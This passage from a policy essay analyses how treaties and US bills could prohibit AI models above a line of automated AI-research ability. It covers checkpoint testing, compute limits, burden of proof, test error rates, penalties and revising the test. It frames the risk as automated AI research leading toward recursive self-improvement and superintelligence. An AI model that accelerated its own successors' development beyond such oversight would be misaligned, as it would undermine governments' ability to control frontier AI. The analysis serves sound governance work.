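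To forbid anyone from *building* a prohibited model, states would have to act while it is still in training. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and a certifier could test those. In November 2026, California's government recommended independent safety testing at every stage of training, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

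Testing a checkpoint partway through training can give some warning that the finished model will cross the line. If a 9-fold increase in training multiplies the time horizon by about 7, as assumed earlier, a model halfway through training would have about 54 percent of its final time horizon. With the line at 334 hours, a model that measured more than about 180 hours at that point would be on course to finish above it.

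This estimate is too simple for a legal rule because it comes from comparing finished models. A checkpoint saved before the model has learned to carry out long tasks may fail ones that the finished model will do easily. Testers could give the checkpoint a short version of the missing training, but they would have to guess what training the developer planned.

Testing also takes time. The EU code of practice suggests 20 working days, or four weeks. If a developer stopped 50,000 chips for that long and had no other work for them, it would lose about $67 million of computing at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Letting the run continue avoids this cost, but nearly a third of a three-month run would be finished before the result arrived.

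States could instead rely on forecasts, since developers often train small models first to predict how a large one will turn out. On the same assumption as before, a model trained with a hundredth of the computing has about 1/57 of the full-size model's horizon, so a small model with a horizon of 6 hours predicts a large one with about 340 hours, just above the line. But if a ninefold increase in training multiplies the horizon by 5.7 or 8.4 instead of about 7, the forecast is about 230 or 515 hours, so the verdict depends on which figure the certifier believes. The campaign group PauseAI includes expected capabilities in its proposed threshold, but Scholefield and colleagues note that the group considers them hard to predict and the threshold perhaps hard to enforce.

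Basing the law on forecasts would also tend to make the certifier stricter over the years, whether or not it should be, because it would learn only about the forecasts that were too low. If a forecast wrongly permits a model, tests on the finished model will probably reveal the error, but nobody builds a model that a forecast wrongly stops, so nobody finds out about that mistake.

A ban on *keeping and using* a model above the line avoids the guesswork, since testers would have the finished weights. By then, however, the developer has paid for the model, and its government may badly want to keep it. Somebody may also have copied it, since a model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Even a developer that deleted every copy would know how it made the model and could make it again in a few months.

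### Two draft treaties

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose to limit computing rather than test research ability, largely because it is difficult to act on a test in time. MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its researchers' proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), aims to halt progress before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. A test that recognises such a system once it exists would be too late.

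The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, from November 2025, would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they think the harm from setting it too high would be enormous. They estimate that training the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models like these, but nobody could train another with that many operations.

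To check compliance, inspectors would have to find the chips. The draft would not allow groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 could break the monitoring rule in 18 days, when it reached 10²² operations, but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ and break the ban.

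Better methods would erode this limit, as they would any compute threshold. After three years at the halving rate assumed earlier, a permitted run would have more effective compute than the runs that produced either of those models. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research too, including some research into better algorithms. Inspectors would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. So a treaty that limits computing to avoid measuring ability would still depend on judgement, because someone would have to decide which research is dangerous.

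The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 gives compute a smaller role. A run above a compute threshold would be subject to oversight but would remain legal unless the network of safety institutes found its risks unacceptable and paused it. The institutes would use the threshold as what some researchers call an "initial filter" to identify which developers to audit.

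This arrangement suits a line on AI research ability because inspectors would know about a large run before it began and could be in place to test checkpoints. But it postpones the hard decision about what level of ability makes the risk unacceptable. Until that is settled, the network would decide each case afresh, with the developer's government arguing for leniency.

There is little agreement even about where to put the filter. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousand-fold range. One proposed treaty has several tiers. Above 10²³ operations, only a joint international laboratory could develop models, and above 2.5 × 10²⁵ nobody could.

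US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a domestic version in 2025. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text on congress.wiki requires a plan for Congress that analyses the test results, including those on "automated AI development capabilities", and recommends standards and licensing rules. Congress would therefore have test results before deciding what legal consequences they should carry. The same order is appealing for a treaty, if there is time for it.

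### Who has to prove what

Test results for most models near the line will be uncertain, so the burden of proof will often decide the case. Suppose a certifier concludes from all the evidence that there is a 30 percent chance a model is above the line. If the authority has to show that the model is more likely than not above it, the model is legal. If the developer has to show with 95 percent confidence that the model is below it, the model is prohibited. The two rules would give opposite results for any model with a probability between 5 and 50 percent of being above the line. Claude Opus 4.6 might well have been in that range for Anthropic's old threshold in February 2026, since the company could not say how far below it the model was.

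Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over who must provide evidence about a model's safety. The researcher Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, and wants tests whose results would persuade the public that a pause was justified. Righetti's example is a randomised trial of whether a model helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil, who have also proposed a treaty, would instead require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

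Righetti starts from the premise that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology but be no help in a laboratory. Passing a test of AI research ability seems similarly inconclusive, since a model can score well on tidy engineering tasks and still have poor research judgement. It is less certain that a model that fails such a test is safe, because the testers may not have got its best performance.

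The kind of trial Righetti wants is easier to run for AI research than for weapons, because nobody has to do anything dangerous. METR's pilot study of people working with a newer or an older Claude model is a small example. A government could present the result of such a trial to a sceptical public without explaining what a time horizon is. But a trial that takes months to organise would often end after the next model had come out.

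The best reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. Making a company prove its case gives it a reason to hand over its best scaffold and its internal usage data, which it would have reason to withhold if the burden were on the authority. Regulators treat new medicines this way, and few people think a government should have to prove a drug harmful before keeping it off the market.

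A developer can't prove that no future tester will find a better way to run its model, so a duty to show that a model is below the line would, taken literally, prohibit every model. The treaty would have to say what evidence is enough. For example, it could require that the model fail the tests after fine-tuning, in several scaffolds, and when run by both a rival team and a neutral one. A developer whose model failed under all of those conditions would have met its burden, and the authority would need new evidence to reopen the case.

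### How American bills divide the burden

Members of Congress and Anthropic have already had to answer these questions in drafting proposals for US law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that were under discussion in early December 2026. Each of the bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had circulated its own draft in October. The last column of the table is an interpretation of where each proposal would put most of the burden.

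| Proposal | Who tests | What would stop a model | Who mainly has to prove the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Failure to meet government standards, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary that it is too dangerous | Shared |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Lack of approval before release | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | A government decision to block it, with no binding federal safety standards | The government |
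| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court order | The government, in court |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a limit on AI research ability. Its sponsors released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. One sponsor, the Republican Celeste Maloy, said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, so the bill would cover unreleased models like Anthropic's Model 2.

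The bill would also let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Congress would leave the agency to decide where to draw the line and how to measure it.

Most of the measures would start after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times as long by then, after five doublings. A model with a 40-hour horizon today would have successors at about 1,280 hours, far beyond the 334-hour line, before the ordinary rules applied. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers almost immediately, but the sponsors say these are for "a serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI points out that this standard relies on judgement, with no stated measurement, and makes the same complaint about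 California's proposals.

Anthropic's draft would be much harder to use against a model. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

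Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the court could act only on an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). AI research ability fits this standard badly. Doing AI research injures nobody, even when a model is very good at it, and the danger comes from successors that may be several generations away. A court could accept that a model was far above the line and still find no imminent threat. Hashim says the draft has separate provisions on automated AI research, and Anthropic has promised revisions, so the final version might restrict the court less.

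A rule of this kind would make it difficult for the United States to comply with a treaty. If the certifier found an American model above the line, the government would have to stop it, but an American judge who did not have to defer to the certifier could disagree. The United States would then be in breach even though its government had not chosen to be. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the certifier's finding binding in domestic law, or at least strong evidence, and every other state in the treaty would have to do the equivalent.

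None of these proposals solves the problem of measurement. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the most important requirements of a proposed federal framework, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods "that do not yet exist". A legislature can order an agency to develop such methods but can't guarantee that they will work.

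### Counting the errors

Even a fairly good test makes many mistakes when few models are above the line. Suppose developers submit 100 models, 5 of which are above it, and the test misses 20 percent of those 5 (1 model) and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 95 (about 10 models). These figures are invented, but they are not pessimistic by the standards of existing tests.

The certifier catches 4 of the 5 dangerous models and passes 1. It also flags an average of 9.5 models that are below the line, so only 4 of the 13.5 flagged models, or about 30 percent, are flagged correctly. A state told that its model had failed could truthfully reply that the finding was more likely wrong than right. Only 1 of the 86.5 models that pass should have failed, so a pass is about 99 percent reliable, but that is mostly because 95 percent of the models tested were below the line.

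Moving the pass mark makes one kind of error less common and the other more common. The table assumes that scores in the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, positioned so that the original pass mark gives the error rates above.

| Pass mark | Missed, of 5 above the line | Wrongly flagged, of 95 below | Share of flagged models that are above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 0.25 (5 percent) | 30 (32 percent) | 14 percent |
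| Original | 1 (20 percent) | 9.5 (10 percent) | 30 percent |
| More lenient | 2.4 (47 percent) | 1.9 (2 percent) | 58 percent |

Compared with the original mark, the stricter one wrongly bans about 27 more models for each additional dangerous model it catches. Moving from the lenient mark to the original wrongly bans between 5 and 6 more for each additional catch. A government that considers a missed model ten times as bad as a wrongly banned one should choose the original mark, and one that considers it a hundred times as bad should choose the stricter mark. States will disagree about this for selfish reasons as well as principled ones. Those with frontier developers would lose the wrongly banned models, while other states would lose much less from a wrongful ban but would share the danger of a missed model.

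A second test helps more than a better pass mark. If an independent team retests the 13.5 flagged models with a test of the same quality, about 3.2 dangerous models and about 1 other are flagged again, so more than three-quarters of the remaining findings are correct. But 1.8 dangerous models get through instead of 1. These figures assume that the two teams make unrelated mistakes, and they would probably share some.

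The proportion of correct findings also rises as models improve. If 50 of the 100 models were above the line, the original test would flag 45 and be right about 40 of them. The treaty's early findings would therefore be its least reliable, but governments would probably judge it by them.

### What a result above the line should lead to

With errors on this scale, what states do about a failed test matters as much as where they put the pass mark. The harshest option is an automatic ban. Powerful states could not negotiate exemptions, and everyone would know the consequence in advance. But in the example it would destroy more than twice as many legal models as illegal ones. Outright prohibition also has supporters in the US Senate. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department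 to police the industry. A permanent ban is better suited to something nobody should ever build than to a model with a borderline score on a set of tasks.

A rebuttable presumption would be milder. A developer whose model failed the test would have to seal the weights and stop using the model, and would then have, say, 60 days to show that the finding was wrong. A wrongly flagged company would face a painful but survivable delay of two months, during which competitors' horizons would grow by about half at the current rate. The treaty would have to limit the rebuttal to evidence that others can reproduce, such as a second test by another team. Otherwise developers would offer staff surveys and confidential interviews, which a rival state could not judge.

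The leaders who signed the September 2026 call wanted a milder response, an institution that could convene states when a threshold was crossed. A false alarm would then do little harm, but a meeting about a real danger protects people only if the states agree on what to do, and the government whose model prompted the meeting has the most reason to delay. Meetings would be more useful as a first step. In the example, states could meet about all of the roughly 35 models that failed at the stricter mark, and apply the presumption only to the 4 or 5 that also failed at the lenient one.

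In its August 2026 report, IFP proposes changing what companies do with their models while keeping the models legal. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set a threshold for each. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications, or researching how to make automation safer. IFP says progress under this arrangement might still be much faster than it is today.

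This approach does less harm to a company that testers have wrongly flagged, because the company can keep earning money from its chips. It also fits the finding that the danger depends on how a laboratory uses a model as well as on the model. But compliance would be hard to check. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors first determine whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. An AI doing research would count as an existing model running, and from the outside it looks much like a model writing code for a customer, so inspectors would have to see what the work was for. They might do better to watch the experiments, since most AI research eventually requires training a model.

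Another option is to limit the speed of AI progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and describes halting AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Measurement errors would do less damage under a speed limit than under a prohibition, because they would make a company somewhat slower or faster rather than decide whether its model may exist. But a speed limit would require measuring the pace of progress, and METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method. Companies at opposite ends of that range would presumably need very different limits.

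Of these options, I think the presumption is the most defensible for a model that has failed two independent tests. It stops the model while the evidence is fresh, and a mistake can be reversed as long as nobody deletes the weights.

### Who may change the test

Models saturate tests and tasks leak, so the tests would need replacing. If every replacement required a new round of ratification, the treaty would usually be using an old test. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for revising compute thresholds. Miotti and Wasil would have states meet at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler would allow changes every couple of months. At the current rate, models' time horizons grow about tenfold in a year and about 50% in two months, so yearly meetings would be too slow for a capability test.

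Governments have usually let an agency set or update technical standards. The EU's AI Act has the EU's AI Office revise its compute threshold, and President Biden's 2023 executive order gave that job to the Secretary of Commerce. Anthropic's draft bill is an exception. According to Hashim, it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass a new law each time.

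States trust an international agency less than their own, so a treaty would probably need to divide control of the test. A technical body could revise the tasks, scaffolds and fine-tuning methods by itself, since these change constantly. Governments would want to keep the decision about what level of ability makes a model prohibited, because that is a political choice.

Updating the test can't be completely separated from moving the line, because replacing easy tasks with hard ones in effect raises it. One safeguard would be to run a set of reference models through both the old test and the new one, and set the new pass mark so that their results stay consistent. This would expose a crude attempt to shift the standard, but it works less well near the line, since all the models that anyone could legally keep would be below it. A rule that no revision applies to a model already under test would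 prevent the most blatant abuse.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a useful precedent for changing the line. Its members can adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without ratifying anything. They first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds vote binds all members, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state must ratify. An AI treaty could similarly require majorities among the states that have frontier developers and among those that don't. However, the first group is so small that a majority of it might mean the United States and China.

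Scher and colleagues accept this openly. Their agreement would begin with an Executive Council of just those two countries, partly because fewer parties can change the rules faster. It would also give each country a veto over any revision that threatened its models.

### Bargaining close to the line

Governments that disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on a capability line, and IFP likewise suggests that concrete thresholds might allow a compromise. But this doesn't help persuade a state whose best model is a few months below the line, because that state knows what it would be giving up.

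Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the gap is still six months and horizons double every 3.6 months, the best Chinese model will be at about 105 hours when the first American model reaches 334. Under the treaty, American developers would stop there and Chinese developers would catch up six months later, eliminating the threefold lead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

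The leading state would therefore want a high line, and the state behind it would want a low one. Without stating this motive, American negotiators could cite respectable evidence for tests of original research, at which models are still weak, and Chinese negotiators could do the same for tests of engineering, at which models are strong. It would be hard to tell arguments about the tests' validity from arguments about national advantage, and the certifier's experts would be drawn into the dispute.

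A leading state might also delay signing until it had a model above the line, then ask for an exemption for existing models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967. India, which first tested one in 1974, has never joined. The effect might be worse with AI because developers can train a model in months, so announcing a cut-off date would encourage every developer to finish its largest training run before then.

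The United States could change the bargain by restricting its own companies first. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that it may be good to begin pacing at home, where pacing means controlling when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. They expect domestic limits to slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. If that is right, the six-month gap would close more slowly than Scher and colleagues suggest. A country with a working domestic limit would also enter negotiations with a tested procedure and less to lose by extending it to others, though it would already have given up part of what it could offer in exchange.

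States could make a veto less attractive by deciding in advance what happens when they fail to agree. Suppose that certificates lapse whenever a revision of the test is more than six months overdue. A country that blocked the new test to protect its own model would then lose that model's certificate anyway. But the rule would do the most harm to the state with the most valuable models in use, so a state that was behind might be tempted to block the revision and let the leader's certificates expire. Alternatively, the old certificates could stay valid, but neither side could use any newer model until they agreed. The leader would keep its lead for now, and both sides would have a reason to resume negotiations.
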